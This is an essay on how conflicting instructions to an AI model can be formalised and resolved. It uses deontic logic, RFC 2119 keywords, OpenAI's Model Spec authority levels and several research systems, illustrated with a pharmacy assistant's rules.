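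Durusau and Knight discuss a messaging standard in which a header indicates the channel from which a message "must be pulled", followed by two sentences with MUST. They read the lower-case word as describing an intended effect and the capitalised one as stating what software has to do to conform. They warn that changing "must" to "MUST" changes the requirements and may call for a new public review. An operator who capitalises "must" in a prompt for emphasis also changes the requirements, but without a review.

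The distinction is also easy to lose. A heading in all capitals turns every "may" into MAY, converting text to lower case removes all the keywords, and spoken instructions to a voice assistant have no capitals.

### "And" and "or" in a prohibition

Suppose the company tightens R2 to "The assistant MUST NOT disclose the patient's address and prescription". The company probably wants to protect both, but the sentence can also mean only that the assistant must not disclose them together. On that reading, a caller could get the address on Monday and the prescription on Tuesday.

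Let a stand for "the assistant discloses the address" and b for "the assistant discloses the prescription". The two readings are:

- O(not (a and b)): the assistant must avoid at least one of the disclosures.
- O(not a and not b): the assistant must avoid both.

Changing "and" to "or" gives the stricter reading, because "not (a or b)" is equivalent to "not a and not b". Likewise, ProofWiki's *Definition:Deontic Logic* includes the axiom that if "a or b" is permitted, then a is permitted or b is. So if neither disclosure is permitted, "a or b" isn't permitted either. With "and", a ban on doing both doesn't determine whether doing only one is allowed.

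The word "or" works differently after MAY and MUST NOT, which can surprise authors. "The assistant MAY refund the customer or send a replacement" lets the assistant choose between the two actions, while "MUST NOT disclose the address or the prescription" forbids disclosing either. Separate rules are the safest way to ban each action, and "MUST NOT do both" is the clearest way to forbid only the combination.

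### Not permitted, or not known to be permitted

Many rule engines use negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the engine can't derive it, whereas ordinary negation requires evidence that the statement is false. If such an engine can't derive a permission for an action, it treats the action as not permitted. If it also blocks every action that lacks permission, the operator has adopted a closure rule, perhaps without noticing.

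Take an engine that stores permissions and prohibitions as separate facts. A developer can tell it to block an act that it knows to be not permitted, or to block any act that it doesn't know to be permitted:

| What the engine derives | Block if known to be not permitted | Block unless known to be permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A permission only | Allows | Allows |
| A prohibition only | Blocks | Blocks |
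| Neither | Allows | Blocks |
| Both | Blocks | Allows |

The setting on the right is cautious when no rule covers an act, because it blocks any act that lacks a permission. But when one rule permits an act and another prohibits it, this setting allows the act, because it checks only for a permission. A developer who wants caution in both cases has to require both a permission and the absence of a prohibition.

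The conditions of a rule raise the same problem. R6 advises against a refund "without a receipt". If the engine finds no receipt in the pharmacy's sales records, it concludes that there isn't one. That is reasonable as long as the records are complete and the database is working. During an outage, the engine finds no receipts, so it applies R6 to every customer.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose the company lets the assistant suggest ibuprofen to patients who are not allergic to it. With negation as failure, an empty allergy field satisfies the condition, even if nobody ever asked the patient about allergies. The engine needs a recorded "no" for this rule, and the assistant should ask if the field is empty.

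## When rules at two levels conflict

If one rule permits a refund and another forbids it, the assistant can comply with both by not making the refund. But when a woman asks which medicines are in her father's order, R1 requires an answer and R2 forbids it, so the assistant has to break one of them.

Rules conflict when nobody can follow all the ones that apply. Following a MUST means doing what it requires. Nobody can break a MAY, so the test for a permission is whether the assistant can use it without breaking another rule. A permission to refund fails that test if another rule bans refunds, so these two rules also conflict, though less seriously.

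Philosophers usually define conflict for requirements only. Goble's *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* describes a normative conflict as a case where somebody ought to do several things and can do each of them, but can't do them all. Each has to be possible by itself because a rule that nobody could follow is just a bad rule. In Goble's example, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon of an important committee meeting. The choice doesn't have to be difficult. If the meeting is crucial and her son is a bit afraid of the circus, Ada should go to the meeting, but she still has two obligations and can fulfil only one.

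A conflict can involve more than two rules. Suppose the answer to a question takes 60 words and its warnings take another 60. With R3's limit of 100 words, the assistant can follow any two of R1, R3 and R4, but not all three. A tool that compares rules two at a time would miss this conflict. A single rule can also conflict with itself. If two customers complain that the same medicine was missing from their orders, and the pharmacy has one pack left, R7 favours giving it to each of them.

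### Conflicts that depend on the facts

Some rules contradict each other as written. For example, "The assistant MUST refund opened medicines" and "The assistant MUST NOT refund opened medicines" conflict for every opened medicine, and a reader can see this without knowing who the customer is.

R1 and R2 are different. The assistant can follow both for years if only patients ask about their prescriptions. The contradiction appears when somebody adds the facts of the woman's question. Let a stand for "the assistant answers her question" and d for "the assistant tells her what her father takes":

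1. She has asked about an order (fact).
2. If she has asked about an order, Oa (R1).
3. Oa (from 1 and 2).
4. The assistant can't answer without telling her, so d is true in every possible situation where a is (fact).
5. Od (from 3 and 4, by inheritance).
6. O(not d) (R2, since she isn't the patient).

Line 5 uses a slightly broader form of inheritance, which also covers what an act makes unavoidable in practice. If she had asked when the parcel would arrive, line 4 would be false, and the assistant could answer her without breaking R2.

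Whether two rules conflict depends on what counts as possible. Goble allows any reading, from logical consistency to what a particular agent can do. Six safety warnings of 15 words each take 90 words, so an assistant that has to give them can still follow R3. If the company rewrites them at 20 words each, R3 and R4 conflict, even though neither rule has changed.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes the same problem in a simulated cleaning robot with four norms: keep all the rooms clean, don't get damaged, don't injure people or let them get injured, and don't talk to people while they are speaking. The norms don't contradict each other, but some messes damage a robot that vacuums them, so it can't always keep a room clean and avoid damage. Other messes injure anyone who walks into them. If a person is talking as she walks towards one of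 these and the robot doesn't have time to clean it up, the robot can protect her only by interrupting.

Finding such conflicts in advance requires describing the messes and the people as well as the norms, because the search will miss any conflict that depends on a fact the description leaves out.

### Three patterns of overlap

In 1958 Alf Ross sorted conflicts between two rules into three patterns, based on how much the rules overlap in the cases they cover. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) builds on these patterns in a logic for programs that track what people require of them.

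| Pattern | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total-total | Both rules cover the same cases | "MUST refund opened medicines" and "MUST NOT refund opened medicines" |
| Total-partial | One rule's cases all lie within the other's | "MUST refund a customer who received the wrong medicine" and "MUST NOT make refunds" |
| Partial-partial | Each rule also covers cases that the other doesn't | R1 and R2 |

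A total-total conflict probably means that the author made a mistake, or changed their mind and forgot to delete the old rule. In the total-partial example, the author most likely wanted an exception and left out the word "except". Partial-partial conflicts are the easiest to overlook because both rules work well in most of the cases they cover.

Rules can overlap without conflicting. Take the rules "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional". Earlier work on software agents treated this as a conflict and gave priority to the more specific rule. Olson and colleagues argue that there is no conflict, because any kind of cooking on Monday satisfies the first rule. An obligation to do something of a general kind leaves open how to do it, whereas a prohibition covers every act of that kind.

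General rules may conflict only in some circumstances. "The assistant MUST compensate a customer who received the wrong medicine" is consistent with "The assistant MUST NOT make refunds" as long as the assistant can send a replacement, but the two rules conflict when the medicine is out of stock. By contrast, "MUST refund" always conflicts with "MUST NOT pay customers" because every refund is a payment.

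The four clashes among the pharmacy's seven rules are all partial-partial:

| Rules | Levels | They clash when | They would not clash if |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | MUST, MUST NOT | A woman asks which medicines are in her father's order | Her father asked |
| R3, R4 | MUST, SHOULD | A patient asks about six medicines, and the warnings exceed 100 words | He asked about one medicine with a short warning |
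| R5, R6 | MAY, SHOULD NOT | A customer without a receipt wants $30 back | She found the receipt |
| R6, R7 | SHOULD NOT, SHOULD | A customer without a receipt complains and will accept only a refund | He accepted a replacement |

### Every pairing of levels

Philosophers' definitions of conflict don't distinguish between the adherence levels. Goble uses "ought", "must" and "should" more or less interchangeably, so his O could stand for MUST or SHOULD. The definitions of the levels therefore have to determine what happens when rules at two levels conflict. In the table below, both rules concern the same act, p, under the same conditions.

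| Pairing | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MUST p, MUST NOT p | Conflict | Either choice breaks a rule |
| MUST p, SHOULD NOT p | Depends on SHOULD NOT | The MUST may be a valid reason to do p |
| SHOULD p, MUST NOT p | Depends on SHOULD | The MUST NOT may be a valid reason to omit p |
| SHOULD p, SHOULD NOT p | Conflict | Either choice departs from a recommendation |
| MAY p, MUST NOT p | Conflict, unless the MAY is an exception | The assistant can't use the permission without breaking the ban |
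| MAY p, SHOULD NOT p | Depends on both words | Harmless if p is only "not forbidden", a conflict if p needs no justification |
| Option to do p, MUST p | Conflict | The option includes permission to omit p |
| Option to do p, SHOULD p | Depends on SHOULD | Harmless under weak necessity, a conflict if omitting p needs a valid reason |
| Bare permission for p, MUST p | Harmless | Whatever is obligatory is permitted |

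People often combine MAY with SHOULD NOT in everyday life. A landlord can tell a tenant that she may smoke on the balcony but shouldn't, and she will understand him. This fits the reading of SHOULD as weak necessity, because some acceptable acts are worse than others. The two rules conflict if SHOULD NOT means that she needs a good reason to smoke there and MAY means that she doesn't.

The permission itself doesn't seem to be a good reason to depart from the advice, because it removes an objection to an act without giving anyone a reason to do it. The MAY could still be an exception to the advice, but that depends on what its author intended and had the power to do.

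A SHOULD and a SHOULD NOT for the same act conflict on every reading, but the readings differ on whether the assistant can avoid a breach. If each recommendation is a valid reason to depart from the other, the assistant can do either, and the act is in effect optional. The author probably didn't intend that, since an author who didn't mind either way had no need to write two recommendations. If neither is a valid reason to depart from the other, the assistant will breach one of them whatever it does. Under weak necessity, a single ranking can't support both rules, because the assistant would have to both do and not do the act in the best situations. McNamara's weaker logic does allow such pairs.

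### Is a competing MUST a valid reason?

People disagree most about conflicts between a MUST and a SHOULD. R3 and R4 conflict in this way when a patient asks about six medicines, even though one rule concerns length and the other content.

On one view there is no conflict. Bradner doesn't limit what can count as a valid reason to depart from a SHOULD, and being required to do something else looks like an excellent one. If R4 is read as a strict duty to weigh the matter, R3 is a valid reason to leave out some warnings, and an assistant that does so after thinking it through has followed both rules. This view also explains why so many people expect a MUST to beat a SHOULD, even where nobody has written that rule.

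There are three objections, and they seem to me stronger than the usual confidence in MUST would suggest.

One is that Bradner has in mind reasons that arise "in particular circumstances", but R3 applies to every reply. If the operator cut the limit to ten words, hardly any reply could contain a warning. R4 would remain in the prompt but have no effect, because of a rule that doesn't mention warnings.

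Another is that a valid reason has to outweigh the harm of departing from the rule. If every MUST automatically counts as a valid reason, the assistant has nothing left to weigh. R3 may exist only because the chat window is small. It is a MUST, so it has no exceptions, but that doesn't show that its purpose matters more than keeping drowsy patients off the road.

A MUST is absolute only within its own document. If any MUST were a valid reason to depart from a SHOULD, the operator could override any of the company's SHOULD rules by writing a MUST that contradicts it.

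The first view is right when one author wrote both rules. That author chose a word that allows exceptions for only one of them, so the assistant can reasonably treat the MUST as a valid reason for an exception to the SHOULD. Even then, the exception covers only what the MUST makes impossible. If three of the six warnings fit into 100 words, R3 doesn't justify leaving out all six. When the rules have different authors, as with R3 and R4, the levels alone can't establish that the MUST is a valid reason, and the rules conflict.

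### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

A program that uses standard deontic logic can't represent a conflict between two MUST rules at all. Let p stand for "the assistant tells the woman what her father takes". Axiom D, which rules out anything being both obligatory and forbidden, gives a contradiction at once:

1. Op (R1, applied to her question)
2. O(not p) (R2)
3. Op → not O(not p) (axiom D, written as an "if" statement)
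4. not O(not p) (from 1 and 3, contradicting 2)

*Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (Goble, 2009) starts from the observation that conflicts seem common, yet the standard logic declares them impossible. The obvious remedy is to delete the axiom D. In 1962, E. J. Lemmon did so indirectly by proposing to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is equivalent to D given the rest of the logic.

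Without D, lines 1 and 2 are consistent. However, the logic still contains aggregation, the principle that Op and Oq together give O(p and q). This follows from axiom K and necessitation, and it leads to a different disaster:

1. Op
2. O(not p)
3. O(p and not p) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. (p and not p) → q (a theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction)
5. Oq (from 3 and 4, by inheritance)

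Here q can be any statement, including "the assistant emails the prescription to a newspaper". A conflict over one question about one order therefore makes every act both obligatory and forbidden, which logicians call deontic explosion.

Programs that plan by probability have a similar problem. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a method that looks for the plan most likely to satisfy all of a robot's norms. If the robot can't satisfy them all, every plan has a probability of zero, so the method ranks a plan that cleans most of the rooms no higher than one that injures somebody. Their own method lets the robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty for doing so.

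### Which premise to give up

One reply is that lines 1 and 2 use different "oughts". R1 comes from the operator and R2 from the company, so a logic could have a separate O for each author, much as Héctor-Neri Castañeda had separate ones for different institutions. "The operator requires p" and "the company requires not p" are consistent.

This doesn't help with R6 and R7, because they have the same author. It also prevents the assistant from combining rules that don't conflict. Suppose the company requires it to refund or replace a damaged medicine, and the operator forbids refunds. The assistant has to send a replacement, but neither author's rule requires one on its own, so neither O applies to it. Goble makes this objection with an example from John Horty, in which Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight.

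A more popular reply is to drop aggregation, which blocks line 3. Bernard Williams suggested this in 1965, Bas van Fraassen worked out a formal version in 1973, and Ruth Barcan Marcus took it up again in 1980. In van Fraassen's first account, something is obligatory if fulfilling a single instruction requires it. One instruction requires the assistant to tell the woman, another requires it not to, and none requires it to do both.

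*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble, 2003) interprets one such logic, P, using rankings of situations. Roughly, p is obligatory if it holds in some situation and in every situation that ranks at least as high. Suppose telling the woman and keeping quiet can't be compared, and nothing ranks higher than either. Each is then obligatory, but no situation contains both, so O(p and not p) is false. If every pair of situations can be compared, and the ranking meets certain other conditions, the result is standard deontic logic, in which conflicts are impossible.

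Without aggregation, the assistant in the damaged medicine case can't combine "refund or replace" with "don't refund", so it can't conclude that it has to replace the medicine. Van Fraassen raised this kind of worry himself.

It is tempting to keep aggregation for obligations that are compatible with each other. That would settle the damaged medicine and still block line 3, but the explosion comes back by another route. Let q be anything possible, such as "the assistant insults the customer":

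1. O(p or q) (from Op, by inheritance)
2. O(not p or q) (from O(not p), by inheritance)
3. O((p or q) and (not p or q)) (from 1 and 2, which are compatible because q is possible)
4. Oq (from 3, because the statement in brackets is equivalent to q)

Everything possible is now obligatory, which is little better than before. The first two lines use the same inference as Alf Ross's letter example. It seemed odd but harmless there, but it causes real problems when rules conflict.

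That suggests inheritance is the premise to restrict. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins also ask whether norms in legal logics extend to whatever they imply. In several papers, Goble allowed inheritance from an obligation only when the negation of what it requires isn't also obligatory. O(p and not p) fails this test, because necessitation makes "not (p and not p)" obligatory. Necessitation therefore has a practical use here, although it otherwise adds only obligations that nobody can break.

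Goble later became less optimistic about these logics. Suppose the operator writes that the assistant MUST tell the caller what is in an order and give the delivery date. The company writes that the assistant MUST NOT tell the caller what is in the order and MUST log the call. Neither rule forbids giving the delivery date or logging the call, but restricted inheritance can't derive both duties, because at least one of the two rules conflicts with its own negation.

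His newest proposal limits the rule that logically equivalent statements can replace each other after an O. Statements that differ only in word order, or in similarly simple ways, remain interchangeable, but the assistant can no longer infer "post the letter or burn it" from "post the letter". The proposal gives the right results for the delivery date, the log and the damaged medicine. Explosion is impossible because any derived obligation mentions only things that the original obligations mention, so a clash over a father's prescription can't produce a duty to insult anybody.

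Goble admits that the restriction looks ad hoc and that the logic still lacks an account of what its formulas mean in terms of possible situations. Other logicians keep inheritance but reject line 4 of the explosion proof, using "paraconsistent" logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In those logics the assistant can still have a single obligation both to tell the woman and not to tell her, which it can't fulfil. A second version of Goble's proposal avoids even that by combining only compatible obligations, so the assistant has one obligation to tell her and another not to, but no single obligation to do both.

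## Strength of wording, rank of source and weight

Goble's logics let R1 and R2 both bind the assistant without making every other act obligatory, but the assistant still has to break one of the two rules. To choose, it needs a way to put one ahead of the other. It could go by level, so that a MUST comes before a SHOULD; by rank, so that the company's rules come before the operator's; or by weight, which is how much breaking the rule matters.

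People confuse strength of wording, rank of source and weight because the three often agree. Bradner wanted writers to save MUST for rules that prevent harm or keep systems working together, so in a well-edited standard the MUSTs are mostly the rules that matter most. A company that outranks its operators is also likely to write the safety rules itself and let operators set the tone of voice. But prompts don't get the editing that standards do, and an operator may write MUST for a minor preference, such as shorter replies.

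The pairs below separate the orderings. Each entry shows which rule an ordering favours.

| Rules that clash | Level | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 (operator): MUST keep replies under 100 words. R4 (company): SHOULD give the safety warnings | R3 | R4 | R4 |
| Operator: MUST begin each reply with the customer's name. Operator: SHOULD begin with the recall notice if the maker has recalled her medicine | The name | Tie | The recall notice |
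| Company: MUST begin each reply with the company's greeting. Operator: MUST begin with the emergency number if a customer can't breathe | Tie | The greeting | The emergency number |

A rule's level and its author's rank stay the same from one conversation to the next, but weight depends on the particular breach. Replies of 104 and 400 words both break R3, though hardly anyone would mind the first. Some warnings also matter more than others. The last column is therefore a judgement about typical breaches.

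### R3 against R4

Suppose a patient asks about her six medicines, and the assistant has to answer in a single reply. If the warning for each medicine takes 20 words, all six take 120, and a reply of under 100 words has room for at most four.

If level is 2 for MUST and 1 for SHOULD, and rank is 2 for the company and 1 for the operator, then R3 has level 2 and rank 1, while R4 has level 1 and rank 2.

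- **Level first:** Compare the levels, and use rank only to break a tie. R3 has 2 and R4 has 1, so R3 prevails. The assistant gives four warnings and leaves out two.
- **Rank first:** Compare the ranks, and use level only to break a tie. R4 has 2 and R3 has 1, so R4 prevails. The assistant gives all six warnings and exceeds the limit.

A dictionary orders words the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Neither procedure's result depends on how far the reply exceeds the limit or which two warnings the patient would miss.

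The procedures disagree only when one rule has the higher level and the other has the higher rank. Among the four clashes in the pharmacy's rules, that happens once:

| Clash | Level first | Rank first |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | R2, because the levels tie and the company outranks the operator | R2 |
| R3, R4 | R3 | R4 |
| R5, R6 | R6, if MAY counts as the lowest level | R6 |
| R6, R7 | No result | No result |

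The condition on R5 matters because a permission requires nothing, so placing MAY below SHOULD NOT wrongly treats it as a weak requirement. If rules were ranked by level first, a permission meant as an exception would lose to the rule it was supposed to limit.

Comparing levels before rank also gives operators a reason to write MUST even when they mean SHOULD. If the company's SHOULD overrides an operator's SHOULD, the operator can reverse that result by changing its rule to a MUST. The company can respond by turning its own SHOULDs into MUSTs. Once every rule is a MUST, the levels always tie and rank decides every conflict between authors, but the company can no longer show which of its rules allow exceptions.

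Comparing ranks first, as in the legal maxim that higher authority prevails, has a different drawback. Suppose the company advises using the 24-hour clock, but an operator insists on writing times as "half past five" because many of its elderly customers misread 17:30. The company's mild preference wins, even though the operator knows its customers better and has the stronger reason.

### Whose rule counts

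There is a general argument against using levels to settle conflicts between authors:

1. A level shows how much departure from a rule its author tolerates.
2. When rules by different authors conflict, the question is whose rule counts.
3. No level answers that question.
4. So a level by itself can't settle a conflict between authors.

The argument depends mostly on line 3. The company can accept that the operator's MUST means the operator tolerates no reply over 100 words, and still hold that the patient should get her warnings. If a foreman tells a decorator that the hall must be blue, and the owner has said that it should be white unless the shop has run out, the foreman's firmer wording is not a reason to paint it blue.

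If levels settled conflicts between authors, a customer with no standing could override R6 by typing "You MUST refund me $500", because MUST is the highest level and R6 is only a SHOULD NOT.

Bradner writes in his memo that a keyword's force depends on the document it appears in, so a reader can't tell from the word alone how strongly a rule binds. This gives line 3 only limited support, because the remark concerns a document's status and not a dispute between authors. Bradner also doesn't explain how to compare a MUST in an optional standard with a SHOULD in a required one.

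### When a MUST can prevail

One objection is that a document can stipulate that MUST overrides SHOULD. The company could write, "If two instructions conflict, follow the one marked MUST, whoever wrote it." R3 would then override R4 without any reference to rank.

This stipulation works only because the company wrote it. If the operator had written it, the company could object that operators have no power to decide when company rules give way, and the assistant would again have to work out whose rule applies. A stipulation settles the conflict only if its author has the authority to settle it. A joint agreement between the company and the operator would also work. Citing RFC 2119 alone would not, because Bradner's definitions contain no rule for conflicts.

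The stipulation would let operators override any SHOULD rule set by the company, which may make sense for rules about the style of replies but not for rules about warnings of internal bleeding.

The other objection is that a SHOULD yields to a MUST by definition, because a competing MUST is a valid reason to depart from the SHOULD. R4 would then give way without any conflict to settle.

The objection is right that R4 can give way, but R3's level isn't the reason. Suppose the operator deleted R3 and the assistant learned that the pharmacy's screen cuts off every message after 100 words. This fact has no level, yet it is an excellent reason to put the most important warnings first and leave the others for a later message. If R3 stays, whether R4 gives way depends on the reason behind R3, judged by the company's standard for exceptions to R4.

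So the argument holds, with a qualification. Levels can settle a conflict between authors if someone with the authority to do so has made them the test. Otherwise the level of the higher-ranking rule still matters, because it shows how much room that rule's author leaves for other people's rules. R2 leaves the operator no room, but R4 leaves some, so under R4 the assistant could respect both authors by shortening the warnings until all six fit. An assistant that compared only ranks would follow R4 and ignore the limit altogether.

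### Authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It puts something close to rank first. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority, which is unrelated to its adherence level:

| Authority | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
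| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | Root instructions; system messages can override the Model Spec's own system rules |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers who build on the models, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher authority; developers can explicitly override the defaults |
| User | People who use the product, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher authority; users can explicitly override the defaults |
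| Guideline | The Model Spec only | Any of the above, even by implication |
| None | Quoted text, tool results and similar material | No override needed, since the model ignores such instructions by default |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with one of higher authority, has been replaced by a later message of the same authority, or looks like a mistake. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

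This ordering doesn't depend on whether a developer wrote MUST or SHOULD. The customer who demands $500 in capitals still has only a user's authority, and a web page containing the same sentence has none. The wording still matters because the model has to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its letter, and a developer's MUST is good evidence that the developer doesn't want exceptions.

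A rule's authority can be lower than its author's rank. OpenAI outranks everyone else in the system, yet it deliberately gives many of its own rules the lowest authority. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has a similar example, in which the model should generally "roast" a user who asks for it despite a policy against abuse, because OpenAI chose to let users override that policy.

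A default of this kind resembles a SHOULD in that both allow exceptions. The assistant may depart from a SHOULD on its own if it has a valid reason, but it has to follow a user-level default until someone with enough authority lifts it, with or without giving a reason. A rule can allow one kind of exception without the other. For example, the company could make R4 a SHOULD that no operator can override. The assistant could then skip a warning already on the screen, but the operator couldn't ban warnings. The company could also write a MUST that operators may switch off.

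Weight matters mostly when OpenAI decides how much authority to give a rule. It reserves root authority largely for prohibitions on conduct such as contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law. After that, the model compares the rules' levels of authority and doesn't have to assess again how bad a breach would be.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model within the bounds set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" but regrets one demotion. The principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from root to user authority. OpenAI wrote the principle in both versions,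 so the rule lost authority even though its author's rank did not change.

The revision also organises the document around five values, including minimising harm and helping people make their own choices. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation and means more than following instructions literally. As thezvi points out, the five values often conflict. A model that has to trade them off needs some sense of their relative weight, which the ordering of authority doesn't provide.

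thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Guidance of that kind relies more on judgement, and good judgement would probably favour R4, since a conscientious pharmacist wouldn't leave out a warning about internal bleeding to save 20 words. Character can't replace rank, though. A pharmacist of excellent character still needs to know whether head office or the branch manager has the last word on refunds.

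### Subject before wording in Springdrift

A program can also put subject matter first. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs a language-model agent over weeks or months and uses fixed rules to resolve conflicts between norms. Each norm has a tier, a strength (Required, Ought or Indifferent) and a mark that shows whether it can be followed.

The tiers go by subject. There are 14, and the ones in use include these, with a higher number taking priority:

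| Tier | Priority |
|---|---|
| Ethical/Moral | 6000 |
| Legal | 5000 |
| Safety (Physical) | 3500 |
| Professional Ethics | 2000 |
| Etiquette | 1000 |
| Operational | 100 |

The program compares a norm on the user's side with one on the system's side, after setting aside norms that are impossible to follow or marked Indifferent. No user norm can override a system norm that is both Ethical/Moral and Required. Otherwise, the norm in the higher tier takes precedence. Strength matters only when both norms are in the same tier, in which case Required takes precedence over Ought.

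If R3 is Operational and R4 concerns physical safety, R4 takes precedence. Comparing the sources' ranks first gives the same result, but because of who wrote each rule. Under Springdrift, R4 would take precedence even if the operator had written it and the company had written R3, because warnings would still be about safety.

Subject matter is only a rough guide to weight. A Legal norm with strength Ought overrides a Safety norm with strength Required, so advice to include the pharmacy's registration number would override a requirement to warn about bleeding if somebody filed the advice under Legal.

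Brady tested the rules on all 7,056 ordered pairs of 84 types of norm. The program reached a result for every pair, and a given pair always gave the same result. Tiers decided 2,132 pairs and strength only 110, so the wording seldom mattered. The test also shows that the program doesn't treat the two sides of a pair quite equally. Half of the 84 types are impossible to follow, so if an impossible norm on either side ended the comparison, three quarters of the pairs would end there. The published figure is half, which fits a check applied to one side only.

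The test covers only the ordering, not whether the agent behaves more safely. The rules also don't check whether two norms really conflict, since they compare the norms' tiers and strengths but not the acts the norms concern. In one of Brady's examples, a Legal norm defeats a request to send a client an unreviewed report, and the program blocks the email. In another, a Legal norm defeats a request to research European AI regulation, and the research goes ahead because the system's values have prevailed. Allowing the research is plainly right, but comparing tiers does not distinguish this case from the first.

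Before any of this, a separate scorer estimates how far an action departs from what the operator wants. It multiplies the importance of each feature by the size of the departure, adds the products, and divides by the highest possible total, which is 200 for eight features each scored up to 5 for importance and 5 for departure. In Brady's example, a report with a total of 22 scores 0.11, which is below the default threshold of 0.35, so the program accepts it without comparing any norms.

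This is a numerical version of weight, and because it averages across features, it makes one severe breach look minor. An action that departs as far as possible on one feature of the highest importance, and not at all on the other seven, has a total of 25 and a score of 0.125. Under the published formula, a reply that is perfect except for a missing warning about a fatal interaction could pass without reaching the tiers, unless another check caught it.

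### Grading breaches by severity

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act under shared norms, offers a way to grade breaches without adding them up. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues object to measuring severity by penalties. If a robbery typically gets six months in prison and a murder 25 years, one murder would count as being as bad as 50 robberies. Penalties are also decided after the breach, and a court may excuse an undercover policeman who took part in a robbery because the alternative was a killing.

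They instead use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of norms by how severe it is to break them and leaves other pairs unranked. Situation A is better than situation B if A complies with a norm that B breaks, and breaking that norm is more severe than breaking any norm that only A breaks.

For a patient with one medicine, suppose that leaving out the warning is more severe than exceeding 100 words. Their method then gives four places:

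| Reply | Rules it breaks | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with the warning | None | 1 |
| Long, with the warning | R3 | 2 |
| Short, without the warning | R4 | 3 |
| Long, without the warning | R3 and R4 | 4 |

If nobody has ranked the two breaches by severity, the middle rows tie for second place and the last row moves up to third. The table doesn't depend on whether a rule says MUST or SHOULD, or on who wrote it. But somebody has to decide which breach is more severe, and the company and the operator may disagree about that too.

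Gasparini and colleagues illustrate the method with a patrol boat, a helicopter and a drone that guard a restricted stretch of sea. The drone must monitor the area and must not reveal its location. If an unauthorised boat appears, one of the three must intercept it, and if none does, one of them must report it. Sending the drone to intercept reveals its location and stops it from monitoring the area. The designers can accept that, because their main concern is that no boat gets in unreported. Given the severity order, a program can check whether the team can always intercept or report a boat without committing any breach above a chosen grade.

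The method assumes that the norms don't conflict. It ranks the ways agents can fall short of an ideal they could have reached, so it doesn't officially cover the case of the patient with six medicines, for whom no reply satisfies both R3 and R4. One could delete the first row and choose the best of the rest, but that would mean using the severity order to resolve a conflict, which is a bigger task than grading failures. The company and the operator would have to agree to that use.

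### Scales set by someone other than the author

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users choose how strictly an agent follows a set of rules. A user picks one or more "constitutions", such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and sets each on a scale from 1 to 5. A second agent, the "superego", checks the first agent's plans against these settings before the first agent acts. A "universal ethical floor" applies whatever the user chooses.

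The scale measures adherence, but the person who sets it need not have written the rules. A vegan organisation might write that an assistant MUST NOT suggest capsules made with gelatine, and a patient who mostly cares about getting well might set the whole constitution to 2. A level can therefore show the tolerance of whoever set it, so line 1 of the argument about levels needs a small correction. The organisation's MUST NOT has its full force only if the patient gives its document a high setting, which parallels Bradner's remark about documents.

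If the same patient sets one constitution to 5 and another to 2, the assistant can reasonably favour the 5 when they clash, because both numbers reflect her priorities. The comparison doesn't help when different people set the numbers. If an employer sets confidentiality to 3 and an employee sets plain speaking to 5, the numbers don't determine which of them decides what the assistant may tell a client. The ethical floor avoids this problem for the rules it contains because no user can lower it, much as no user can override rules with root authority in the Model Spec.

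The Value Context Protocol, a format for passing such constitutions between systems, separates more of these things. *Module 2*, a lesson on the protocol, describes a short code that combines a persona, an adherence level and the settings in which the constitution applies. In "N5+F+E", for example, N is a persona for child safety, 5 is the level, and F and E stand for family and education. The levels run from 0, which is advisory and never blocks anything, to 5, which allows no exceptions. A separate record identifies the organisation that published the constitution and includes that organisation's digital signature.

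A single number still has to cover a whole constitution, and it also determines how strongly the persona acts. The format records who issued a constitution, but the receiving system only checks whether that issuer is on its trusted list. A pharmacy might trust both its regulator and its software supplier. If the regulator issues a privacy constitution at level 3 and the supplier issues a creative writing constitution at level 5, both can pass every check, but the higher number is no reason to let the supplier's rules override the regulator's.

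## Methods for settling conflicts by priority

An ordering of rules can settle a conflict only once somebody specifies how to apply the ordering. If two rules simply contradict each other, the assistant can follow the higher one. But sometimes a rule applies only because the assistant has obeyed another rule, and sometimes several minor rules conflict with a major one. In these cases, sensible procedures can give different answers from the same ordering.

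### Three legal maxims

Lawyers have three old maxims for laws that contradict each other. The law from the higher authority prevails under *lex superior*, the more specific law under *lex specialis*, and the later law under *lex posterior*. Designers of multi-agent systems borrowed all three and, as Olson and colleagues describe, commonly apply them one after another until no conflict is left.

Suppose the company wrote its rules for the pharmacy's assistant in January and the operator wrote its own in March. The maxims then favour these rules:

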